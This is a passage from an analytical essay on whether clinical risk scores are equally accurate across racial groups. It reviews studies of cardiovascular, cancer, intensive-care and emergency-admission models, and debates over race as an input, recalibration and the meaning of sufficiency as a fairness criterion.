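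PREVENT can also overestimate risk, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found for three-year risk in people with type 2 diabetes (*Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*). They judged fairness by how well the score ranked patients, which doesn't test sufficiency. In patients without earlier cardiovascular disease, PREVENT's concordance was only 0.465, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A result that poor suggests a problem with the comparison more than with the equations. To make the comparison, Yang and colleagues had to convert ten-year risks into three-year ones.

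### Intensive care and heart failure

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many plans for rationing ventilators gave priority to the patients most likely to survive according to SOFA, a score that counts failing organs. In 2021 Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of dying in hospital. Under such a plan, a Black patient could lose a ventilator to a White patient who was in fact more likely to die. Plečko's Australian study, described earlier, is compatible with an error in the same direction for Indigenous patients, but it adjusted for much more than a severity score.

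Another American Heart Association score, Get With The Guidelines–Heart Failure, predicts death in hospital and helps doctors decide who should get intensive or specialist care. It uses race as an input and gives Black patients a lower risk because fewer of them died in the hospitals that supplied the data. Critics worry that it directs care away from Black patients. Coots and colleagues reply that the lower risk may be real in those hospitals. Patients who already see a cardiologist are more likely to be admitted to the cardiology service, and fewer Black patients see one, so the Black patients who are admitted may be unusually well cared for. The same score might underestimate Black patients' risk in a hospital that mainly serves poor patients, which would have to be checked by testing it there.

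### Cancer

Among the cancer models, the race-blind model of colorectal cancer recurrence by Khor and colleagues fails most clearly. It was well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for Black patients. The model is meant to help doctors decide how closely to monitor patients after surgery. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. The table shows recurrence above and below a predicted risk of 5%, for the race-blind model and for one that includes race.

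| Group | Patients | Score below 5%: race-blind | Score below 5%: with race | Score above 5%: race-blind | Score above 5%: with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,249 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Black | 554 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 6.4% | 6.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 490 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 16.3% | 14.4% |

With the race-blind model, a "low-risk" Hispanic patient was about five times as likely to have a recurrence as a "low-risk" White patient, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The risk categories are broad, so some of the difference could arise because Hispanic patients' scores lay nearer the cutoff. But every minority group had more recurrences than White patients both above and below the cutoff, which suggests the model underestimated their risk. A hospital that monitored only patients above 5% would miss 12.0% of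 recurrences in Hispanic patients and 3.1% in White patients.

Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, concluded that their model was free of racial bias, but their figures suggest a similar problem. The model predicts death within 180 days, and a flag prompts the doctor to talk with the patient about goals of care. In a test set of 43,274 patients, the ratios of true positive rates, false positive rates and flagging rates between groups all lay between 0.80 and 1.25, the range they had chosen in advance. Yet 28% of flagged Black patients died, compared with 21% of flagged White patients. Among unflagged patients, the figures were 7% and 5%. If the same score means a higher risk for Black patients, some of them will miss a conversation that equally ill White patients have.

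In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which patients would die within five years of having their bladder removed. They discuss sufficiency but chose to compare error rates across groups, which tests separation. That comparison is almost uninformative because their best model predicted death for about 93% of the test patients. Its accuracy was 76.5%. Since 75% of the 16,481 patients died within five years, predicting death for everyone would have been about 75% accurate and produced identical error rates in every group. They don't report whether patients with the same predicted risk had the same survival across groups, so we don't know which group, if any, the model would lead doctors to under-treat.

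### Emergency admissions

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, studied models that predict during an emergency visit whether the patient will be admitted. They used 160,016 visits to an adult hospital in Boston and 22,222 to a children's hospital. Before any repair, predicted and observed admission rates within groups defined by race and gender differed by an average of 8.3 percentage points at the adult hospital and 11.1 points at the children's hospital.

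Those averages leave out the direction of the errors, so they don't show which groups' need for a bed the models underestimated. The outcome, admission, is also a doctor's decision. At the adult hospital, 39% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 14% for Black patients. If doctors admit some groups too rarely, a model that predicts admissions perfectly will underestimate those groups' medical need.

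### Adding race

The most direct repair is to give the model the patient's race. In the colorectal study, this improved calibration for Black patients, but the recurrence rate among low-scoring Hispanic patients fell only from 6.4% to 6.1%. The improvement was much larger for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. The share of their recurrences that the model missed fell from 10.0% to 1.6%, but the share of recurrence-free patients it flagged in that group rose from 64% to 82%. For White patients, the share of recurrences missed rose from 3.1% to 7.9%.

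Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which adds up the recurrences caught, subtracts a penalty for unnecessary monitoring and expresses the result as a share of the best possible total. Adding race lowered net benefit slightly overall, from 65.4% to 64.6%. Net benefit rose for Hispanic and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and fell for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have produced a higher net benefit than using any of the models. The models differ by only a percentage point or two, which may be chance, but these results don't show that better calibration for Black patients led to better decisions for them at this cutoff.

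In diabetes screening, where race-blind models are badly miscalibrated, Coots and colleagues found that adding race changed the recommendation for only 6% of people. Most of them had risks close to the screening cutoff, where screening does about as much good as harm. When benefit was measured relative to screening nobody, the race-aware model's total benefit was 0.2% higher than the race-blind model's. A large failure of sufficiency can therefore do little harm in practice if few patients are near the cutoff, or if mistakes there have minor consequences.

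Khor and colleagues also tried letting every predictor work differently in each group, either by combining race with all the other variables in one model or by fitting a separate model for each group. Neither method did better than their simpler race-aware model. In the combined model, the calibration slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58, which means that predictions were far too extreme. Under either method, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. The Asian and Pacific Islander group, with 490 patients and about 60 recurrences, was too small for reliable estimates of its own coefficients.

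### Measuring what race stands in for

A more appealing repair is to find out why race predicts the outcome and measure the cause instead. The best example comes from kidney medicine. Older equations estimated kidney function from a blood marker, creatinine, and assigned Black patients better function than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. When hospitals simply dropped the adjustment, the equations underestimated Black patients' kidney function. Researchers then replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C. According to Coots and colleagues, the resulting estimates are approximately calibrated across groups without using race. (This is accuracy against measured kidney function, which is a different matter from equal prognosis.)

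Social causes are harder to measure. One version of PREVENT includes an index of deprivation based on the patient's postal area, but the index can't distinguish between neighbours. For lung function, Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite their own group's estimate that social and environmental factors account for 26.3% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and White Americans, and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and White Americans. A model with only those measured factors would still lack much of the information that race carries, whatever explains the rest of the gap.

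Harris and colleagues report that adding race, social factors and their interactions to PREVENT didn't materially change the results at Duke. That is plausible for how well the model ranks patients, but it would be surprising for calibration, because a model refitted with race should at least match the average event rate in each racial group.

### Recalibrating by group

Recalibration corrects a model's output without changing the model. A single correction for everybody can't restore sufficiency, so recalibrating PREVENT for veterans only partly helped Black veterans. Raising everyone's predicted risk by 9% would reduce the slope for Black veterans from 1.29 to about 1.18, but the gap between them and other veterans with the same score would remain.

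A separate correction for each group can close the gap. Harris and colleagues argue that recalibration can't fix errors caused by a different mix of competing deaths, but their argument applies to simple adjustments of a model's baseline or slope. If a researcher instead fits a flexible curve to each group's ten-year event rates, and has enough patients, the corrected scores will match those rates whatever caused the original error. But two patients whose records differ only in race will then get different scores, so anyone who objects to race as an input should object to this too.

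The Californian data show two ways that correcting a score for a single group can go wrong. The first is that the group may have too few events. Only 44 of the 861 Puerto Rican patients developed cardiovascular disease, so the confidence interval for their slope is wide, from 0.54 to 1.36. A correction based on that group alone could plausibly cut a patient's predicted risk by almost half or raise it by a third.

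The other is a group that is too broad. Suppose a hospital multiplies every Asian patient's predicted risk by 0.84, the slope for Asian patients as a whole. The slope for Chinese patients rises from 0.73 to 0.87, so their scores are still too high. The slope for Asian Indian patients rises from 0.99 to 1.18, so their scores, which were almost exactly right, become too low. Narrower groups would avoid this, but each would have fewer events.

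### Multicalibration and other debiasing

Multicalibration corrects predictions for many overlapping groups at once. Lett and colleagues applied it after training in two ways. "Marginal" debiasing checks race and gender separately, so it covers Black patients and women but not Black women as a group. "Intersectional" debiasing checks each combination of race and gender. They also tested a method used during training to find models with good overall accuracy and a low rate of missed admissions in the worst-served group. The table gives averages across the combined race and gender groups.

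| Measure | No repair | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adult hospital | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibration error, children's hospital | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Missed admissions, adult hospital | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Overall accuracy, measured by AUC, stayed within 0.01 of its original value in every comparison. But at the children's hospital, reducing missed admissions from 10.8% to 10.2% made flags somewhat less reliable at very high cutoffs.

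Intersectional debiasing reduced calibration error by 22% at the adult hospital and 28% at the children's hospital. The algorithm was supposed to bring every sufficiently large group to within one percentage point, but the average error on new data was still 6.5 points at one hospital and 8.0 at the other. Part of this error is probably noise, because small groups show calibration error even when a model is perfect. American Indian and Alaska Native men accounted for 0.1% of visits to the adult hospital, or about 80 in each test set. With ten score bands, chance alone would produce an error of around ten points in a group of that size. Their measured error fell from 11.9 points with marginal debiasing to 9.7 with intersectional debiasing, which is close to the error expected from chance, so it is impossible to tell whether any real miscalibration remains.

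Lett and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most of these improvements, but these come from 100 random splits of the same visits. They show that the method consistently does better on these data, but provide little evidence of how it would do with other patients. The algorithm also skipped groups with less than 0.1% of visits, so the smallest groups got no correction of their own.

Carbunaru and colleagues compared three repairs for their bladder cancer model: removing linear correlations between the inputs and race or sex before training, reweighting patients during training, and setting a different cutoff for each group after training. They measured fairness as the ratio between groups' error rates, where 1 means equality. The ratio rose from 0.619 to 0.750 with either decorrelation or separate cutoffs, and to 0.667 with reweighting. The test set contained only 39 Asian patients,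 about ten of them women, so a few patients could account for much of the change.

None of the three methods is designed to achieve sufficiency, and the first could easily damage it. In these data, 80% of Black men and 68% of Asian men died within five years. Removing the correlation between the inputs and race also removes information that could help account for this difference, so the model is more likely to give the same score to patients whose risks differ by race.

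### The dispute over race as an input

Most of these repairs use race somewhere, so choosing among them again raises the question of whether to use race as an input at all, which has divided medical societies. The societies responsible for thoracic surgery and fracture risk tools kept it for accuracy, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi give no figures for how much removing it would have reduced accuracy. Experts on fracture risk disagree about using race. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research reviewed its use in 2024, and experts replying on behalf of the International Osteoporosis Foundation argued in their title that race-specific models "support equitable care".

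The case for keeping race rests on what Ladin and colleagues call "equal treatment for equal risk". If Black patients have a higher risk than White patients with the same clinical record, something missing from the record is making them ill. A race-blind model leaves out that unknown cause. Because it fits the average patient, it is usually more accurate for the majority than for minorities. Ladin and colleagues point out that doctors can take the extra risk seriously without understanding its cause, just as they act on other predictors without knowing exactly how those work.

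Opponents of race coefficients object in principle to judging individuals by their racial group. They also fear that the coefficients will encourage doctors to think of race as biology and make patients trust their doctors less, though Ladin and colleagues know of no direct evidence for the loss of trust. The practical objection seems stronger. Race predicts outcomes because of circumstances such as poverty, pollution and access to care, which differ between places and change over time. For example, the heart failure score's lower risk for Black patients may reflect who got into particular hospitals, and a coefficient like that can mislead doctors elsewhere. If the benefit of using race is as small as it is in diabetes screening, even a modest harm could outweigh it.

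This dispute has to be settled score by score, because the answer depends on how much race adds to the prediction and how much harm an error does. GUIDE, the guidance by Ladin and colleagues, takes that position. Its expert panel met between November 2020 and November 2021, and at least 75% of the panel approved each of the 31 items. The panel generally disliked using race but declined to recommend removing it everywhere.

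GUIDE's rule depends on what the prediction is for. When a doctor and patient use a prediction to choose a treatment, developers may include race only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other information they could obtain, and large enough to change some patients' decisions. When a hospital uses predictions to share out scarce resources, the main consideration should be whether including race reduces disparities. In both cases, developers should explain why they considered race, and doctors should tell patients when a model uses it.

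The rule for treatment decisions leaves room for disagreement because the panel set no threshold for a worthwhile improvement in calibration. In the diabetes example, including race changes some decisions, so race could qualify for inclusion, but the benefit is tiny. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge that race-blind prediction may often be preferable in such cases.

### What the public prefers

Two surveys reported by Adibi and Sadatsafavi suggest that the public is more comfortable with race in medical calculators than recent reforms might imply. In one, Diao and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,750 American adults in 2025. About 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. The wording may have favored the first option, since few people would ask a doctor to ignore information.

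The second is their own 2026 international survey, mentioned earlier for its findings on racial categories. Three quarters of respondents were comfortable with race as a predictor, and 88% were comfortable if the doctor explained why it was used. Only 13% agreed that race should never play a part in clinical decisions. For lung function, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-neutral ones. By contrast, in a survey of 66 American lung specialists, 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% recommended race-specific ones.

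The international survey recruited roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups, so minority views carry more weight, but the totals don't represent any country's population. Only 47% of respondents were comfortable with a calculator that used their postal or ZIP code. This is the survey's most awkward result for reformers, because PREVENT's deprivation index relies on that kind of information to capture social disadvantage without asking about race.

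## What does passing or failing the test show about fairness?

A score can fail a test of sufficiency even if nothing is wrong with its formula, and it can pass while directing care away from sicker patients. The test compares outcomes for patients from different racial groups who have the same score, so the result also depends on how doctors treated those patients, who was included in the dataset, and which outcome the researcher chose.

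### When to expect a pass

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to work out when the best possible model would be sufficient. In these diagrams, a single-headed arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and a double-headed arrow links two things that share an unmeasured cause. Race (A) has only double-headed arrows because Pfohl and colleagues treat it as associated with circumstances that affect the inputs (X) and the outcome (Y), not as a direct cause of either.

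| Diagram | Example | Best race-blind model sufficient? | Best model with race sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ↔ X → Y | One group has higher blood pressure, but the same blood pressure carries the same risk in both | Yes | Yes |
| X → Y ↔ A | Blood pressure is the same in both groups, but one group breathes dirtier air, which the model doesn't measure | No | Yes |
| A ↔ Y → X | A disease is more common in one group and causes the same symptoms in both | No | Yes |
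| Y → X ↔ A | A disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms | No | Yes |

The third diagram shows most clearly that a test can fail sufficiency without being faulty. Suppose a test detects 80% of people with a disease and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people, whatever their race. If 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have the disease, a positive result means a 47% chance of disease in group 1 and a 77% chance in group 2. The test satisfies separation because its error rates are the same in both groups. It fails sufficiency only because the disease is more common in group 2.

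When a race-blind score fails, the groups may differ in some way that the inputs don't capture, but we can't tell from the failure what the difference is. The model may also fit the data badly. A model that uses race should pass under all four diagrams, so if it fails, poor fit is a more likely explanation, unless the data are at fault.

Pfohl and colleagues found a possible example in Californian census data. Their race-blind model for predicting who earns more than $50,000 failed sufficiency for people in the "Other" racial category. Adding race as an input didn't fix this, but fitting a separate model to each group did. They suggest the group made up too little of the data for the shared model to fit it well.

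A pass is ambiguous too. If a person's race can be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs, the best race-blind model behaves like one that uses race, so it passes under any of the diagrams. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can pass.

### Failures that start outside the score

Whether a score passes the test can depend on which causes of death are counted. Suppose that among patients with the same lung function score, 3% of each group die of lung disease within ten years, while 7% of group 1 and 12% of group 2 die of something else, perhaps because group 2 has more dangerous jobs. The score is sufficient for death from lung disease but not for death from any cause, which totals 10% in group 1 and 15% in group 2. If instead lung disease kills 5% of group 1 and 2% of group 2, and other causes kill 5% and 8%, the score fails for death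 from lung disease but passes for death from any cause, because both totals are 10%.

A score can fail the test because doctors treat one group more readily than the other after patients are scored. Raising the undertreated group's scores would make the predictions match the deaths, but wouldn't by itself make care equal.

Treatment decisions can also make an inaccurate score pass the test. Suppose a score gives some patients in group 2 a 40% risk of death, when their risk with intensive care is 25%. During a shortage, the hospital withholds intensive care from everyone with a score above 35%, and 40% of these group 2 patients die. Patients in group 1 with the same score are too ill for intensive care to help, and 40% of them also die. The score passes the test only because the hospital used it to withhold care that would have lowered the death rate among the group 2 patients.

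**Selection into the data.** Pfohl and colleagues also simulated datasets that leave people out. One dataset includes 80% of the people without the event in each group, but only 50% of those with the event in group 1 and 25% in group 2. If each group has 1,000 people and a true risk of 20%, the dataset includes 640 people without the event from each group, plus 100 with the event from group 1 and 50 from group 2. The apparent risks are then 13.5% and 7.2%, so a score that is sufficient in the population fails the test in this dataset.

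Building a model from these data is more worrying. With race as an input, the model can pass the test in the dataset and fail it everywhere else. A predicted risk of 13.5% would correspond to a true risk of 20% in group 1 and 33% in group 2. Nobody could discover this from the dataset alone, because it leaves out the people whose data would show it.

Some kinds of selection don't cause this problem. If inclusion depends only on the inputs or on race, the best model that includes race remains correct in the full population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, that model stays sufficient but loses its calibration. For example, if a dataset includes 80% of people with the event and 40% of those without, a true risk of 20% appears as 33% in both racial groups. The problem arises when inclusion depends on the outcome together with race or the inputs. The heart failure score discussed earlier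 may have this kind of problem if the Black patients who reached the hospitals in its dataset had unusually good access to care.

Measurement error can make a score fail the test when the recorded outcome is less accurate in one group. Coots and colleagues defined diabetes by combining a blood test with a question about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed it, and they point out that the question alone could miss cases in groups with less access to care. Suppose 20% of patients with a given score have diabetes in both groups, but doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in group 1 and 60% in group 2. The recorded rates of diagnosis are then 16% and 12%, so the score fails the test for diagnosis even though it is sufficient for the disease.

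Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this label bias and see no easy solution when only the flawed record is available. They note that researchers often switch to an outcome that is less likely to be recorded wrongly, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor crime. In medicine, death is an obvious candidate.

Errors in the score itself matter too. Suppose the true lung volume averages 4 litres in both groups, and true differences between people account for 95% of the variation in measurements in group 1 but only 80% in group 2, where the equipment is worse. Extreme readings are partly accidents, so the best estimate of a patient's true volume lies between the reading and the group's average:

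$$\text{estimated true volume} = \text{average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{reading} - \text{average}).$$

Patients with a reading of 3 litres have an average true volume of 3.05 litres in group 1 and 3.2 litres in group 2, so a low reading is less serious in group 2. At a reading of 5 litres the order reverses, and the true average is 4.95 litres in group 1 and 4.8 litres in group 2.

Errors in recorded race make a real gap look smaller. For example, if two equally large groups of patients with the same score have risks of 10% and 20%, and the records assign a tenth of each group to the other, the apparent risks are 11% and 19%.

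### Equal costs, unequal health

Passing the test can mislead when the outcome is a poor measure of what doctors care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

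The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was based on insurance claims and didn't use race.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, and for costs it was close to sufficient. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. (This compares only averages. The kinds of cost differed, with more emergency visits and dialysis among Black patients and less surgery and specialist care.)

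The same score failed the test badly when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At a given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. So when a Black and a White patient have the same expected cost, the Black patient tends to be sicker. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, along with distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. If these barriers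 also leave illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap in health is larger than the recorded one.

To estimate the effect on access to the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is widely quoted, but it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not available to any algorithm in advance.

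Their experiments with new models are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. They trained three models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the outcome each was trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
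|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well, so it is hard to tell from ordinary measures of accuracy that the choice of outcome matters. But the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the third.

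Doctors corrected very little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if enrolment had been random among patients with the same score, and 26.9% if doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers predicted an index combining health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

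Coots and colleagues describe two other cases where the choice of outcome matters. The Framingham Risk Score, an early cardiovascular calculator, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well in Black patients but didn't cover heart failure, which was more common among them. A low score could therefore understate their overall cardiovascular risk. A lung cancer model predicts how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. Social conditions shorten Black Americans' average life expectancy, so even an accurate prediction could give them lower priority for screening.

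### A sufficient score that hides risk

A score can also pass for the right outcome while concealing which patients are in danger. In the three-level example, every hundred patients in group 2 include 30 at the low level, 40 at the middle and 30 at the high, with risks of 5%, 15% and 40%. Suppose someone relabels 25 of the low-risk patients and 10 of the high-risk patients as middle. Their average risk is

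$$\frac{25 \times 5\% + 10 \times 40\%}{35} = 15\%,$$

which is exactly the risk the middle level already carries. The score remains sufficient, but ten high-risk patients in every hundred now appear to have an ordinary risk. If the hospital gives extra care only to patients at the high level, all ten miss out, and about four of them die.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group 1 | Group 2, original | Group 2, relabelled |
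|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high scores | 600, 300, 100 | 300, 400, 300 | 50, 750, 200 |
| Flagged for extra care | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 34.8% | 61.5% | 41.0% |
| False positive rate | 6.8% | 22.4% | 14.9% |

The relabelling also brings the groups closer on independence and separation, so a hospital that checked all three criteria would think the score had become fairer. The C statistic in group 2 falls from 0.73 to 0.64, but as explained earlier, unequal C statistics alone don't show that a score is faulty.

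Becker and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiency doesn't prevent this kind of discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the discrimination to redlining, in which a bank judges minority applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their race, the bank's scores are calibrated, even though the bank turns away many people who would have repaid.

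*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives a general method for constructing such scores from true risks, but notes that there is no evidence that organizations deliberately leave out information. Carelessness can have the same effect. For example, a model that relies on past laboratory results may give nearly everyone who rarely sees a doctor a score close to the average. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes the extreme case, a calibrated score that predicts perfectly in one group and carries no information about individuals in the other.

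*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that scores and outcomes alone can't reveal the manipulation. A researcher also needs the patients' other data, to check whether the score's inputs help predict the outcome among patients with the same score. They won't if the score equals the true risk given those inputs, but in the relabelled group they do, because 100 of the 750 patients at the middle level have a risk of 40% and their records would show it. The owner of a commercial score may not release the inputs, however, and the check can't detect risks that depend on information nobody collected.

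### Equal prognosis does not explain the gap

Sufficiency doesn't show why two groups have different scores or different outcomes. For example, researchers disagree about how much of the gap in lung function between Black and White Americans comes from pollution, poverty and other harmful conditions.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that every race-neutral reference equation contains a hidden assumption about this. They think of a person's lung function as an ideal value minus the damage done by social and environmental exposures. For GLI-Global, the implied share of the Black–White gap that comes from exposures is

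$$\phi = \frac{\text{GLI-Global} - \text{GLI-2012 for Black patients}}{\text{GLI-2012 for White patients} - \text{GLI-2012 for Black patients}},$$

where each term is a predicted FEV1 for the same age, sex and height. If GLI-2012 predicts 3.1 litres for a Black man and 3.7 for a White man, and GLI-Global predicts 3.47 for both, the implied share is about 62%.

This matches the estimate for Black adults given earlier, which comes from the 2007–2012 rounds of NHANES. Adibi and Sadatsafavi moved the predictions for Black participants step by step towards those for White participants until the z-scores were as close as possible to GLI-Global's. The share for Asian adults was 39%.

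Both shares are well above the corresponding empirical estimates of 26.3% and 6.6% mentioned earlier. The 62% results from the decision to give four racial groups equal weight in the equation and isn't a finding about lungs. The 26.3% may be too low because it includes only the exposures the survey measured.

The difference affects diagnosis. Suppose a reference value should describe the lungs a Black man would have with White men's average exposures. With a share of 26.3%, that value is 3.26 litres. GLI-Global's value of 3.47 litres would then be too high, so some Black men with healthy lungs would get an abnormal result.

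Survival data can't determine which share is right. As shown earlier, race-neutral equations either all pass or all fail the test at a fixed age, sex and height, whether laboratories use 3.26, 3.47 or 3.7 litres for everyone.

The race-specific adjustment that makes mortality equal at the same score can't be treated as the share due to exposure. Based on the hazard ratios from Gaffney and colleagues, after adjustment for age and sex, the mortality gap would disappear if the reference value for Black patients moved about 113% of the way to the White one, but exposure can't account for more than the whole gap between the two values. After further adjustment for smoking, illness, income and education, the figure is about 63%. It is close to GLI-Global's 62% only by coincidence, and the hazard ratios are too imprecise to establish it reliably.

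The method fails because poverty and discrimination can kill people without affecting their lungs. We would expect equal survival at equal volume if exposures shrink the lungs and small lungs shorten life. We would also expect it if the difference in volume is harmless and Black Americans face other dangers that happen to raise mortality by a similar amount.

Plečko points out that statistical definitions of fairness can't separate the causes of a disparity even with unlimited data. Many causal models can produce the same data, so choosing among them takes experiments or knowledge from outside the dataset, as Kusner and Loftus explain in a 2020 *Nature* essay (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*).

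### Is sufficiency a definition of fairness?

One objection is that a score can be sufficient and still reflect injustice. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as any causal effect with a bias somewhere along its path. Suppose housing discrimination forces Black families into polluted neighbourhoods, where the air damages their lungs and shortens their lives. The effect of race on housing is a bias, so everything that follows from it is unfair with respect to race, including the lung volumes and the deaths. Lung volume could still be sufficient for survival, with the same volume giving the same prognosis in every racial group.

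A difference between groups also doesn't establish a bias. Traag and Waltman require evidence that the difference is a causal effect, and then a judgement that the effect is unjustified. They regard that judgement as an ethical matter that can't be settled with data. On their account, a failed sufficiency test is only a reason to investigate.

Kusner and Loftus favour a different criterion, counterfactual fairness. An algorithm meets it if it would have given the same person the same result had that person belonged to another group. If pollution and poverty account for part of the gap in lung volume, then lung volume in litres fails this criterion, because a Black patient who had grown up as a White person would probably have had larger lungs. But it is hard to say what else about a person's life should change in such a comparison, and Traag and Waltman concede that they have no definitive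 answer.

Other critics don't want to define fairness by any statistical criterion. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider calibration, by which they mean sufficiency, desirable but a weak guarantee of equity. They think decision makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. The resulting scores will usually be calibrated, but they don't think calibration is what makes the approach fair. Coots and colleagues judge an algorithm by its effects on people's lives, which passing or failing the test can't establish.

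The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches a conclusion more favourable to sufficiency by arguing against rival criteria such as independence and separation. Baumann and Loi (2023) point out in *Fairness and Risk* that this supports sufficiency only by ruling out alternatives, and that his argument could hold even if no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness in every case.

One argument that fairness requires sufficiency comes from private insurance. A fair premium should match the risk a customer brings, but nobody can observe an individual's risk, only whether that person later makes a claim. Insurers can observe average claims for groups, and if men and women who pay the same premium have different average claims, one sex is subsidizing the other. The argument depends on the view that insurance exists only to share bad luck among people with similar risks. In many health systems, healthy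 people are also expected to support sick people, and rich people to support poor ones, so the argument doesn't apply directly to medicine.

Sufficiency in medicine is best defended as a condition on what a score means, with questions of justice left to other arguments. Becker and colleagues similarly describe their own measures as measures of disparity, not fairness, because large differences between groups can have legitimate explanations.

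This defence survives the causal objection. If polluted air has damaged a patient's lungs, the doctor still needs to know how likely the patient is to die. A score based on the lungs the patient would have had in cleaner air might be a good basis for compensation, but it would understate the patient's risk of dying. The defence is weaker against the relabelling example, where the score means the same thing in both groups but the hospital still overlooks a third of group 2's high-risk patients. To prevent that, the score must also use the available information about each group equally well.

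## For which decisions is sufficiency the right criterion?

Sufficiency suits decisions where a doctor compares a patient's risk with a cut-off, because one cut-off can serve every racial group only if scores near it mean the same risk in each group. It helps less when a low score bars someone from a job or determines a disability payment. For example, two people with the same lung function and the same chance of survival may still differ in the work they can do or the loss they have suffered.

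### One cut-off for everyone

Suppose a treatment prevents a fraction r of events, and its side effects are as bad as k events per patient treated. A patient with risk p gains r × p from treatment and loses k, so treatment is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{k}{r}.$$

The patient's race matters to this rule only if it affects r or k.

Guidelines from two American heart associations in 2019 advised doctors to consider a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease was above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin when it was above 20%. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, estimate that a moderate dose prevents 27.5% of these events. Treating 1,000 patients with a risk of 7.5% would then prevent about 21 events, so a cut-off of 7.5% implies that treating those patients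 does about as much harm as 21 events would.

The guidelines assumed that statins reduce risk by a similar proportion in all groups. If statins prevented only 20% of events in one group, that group's cut-off should be 10.3%, no matter how well calibrated the score is.

Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues, in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, trace the 7.5% cut-off to a 2013 committee that weighed the cardiovascular events that statins prevent against the extra cases of diabetes they cause. If the committee had counted one event as equal to one case of diabetes, the cut-off would have been about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high ones. The committee thought a heart attack or stroke was worse than diabetes, which should push the cut-off lower still. Foryciarz and colleagues therefore regard 7.5% as expert consensus rather than the result of a calculation.

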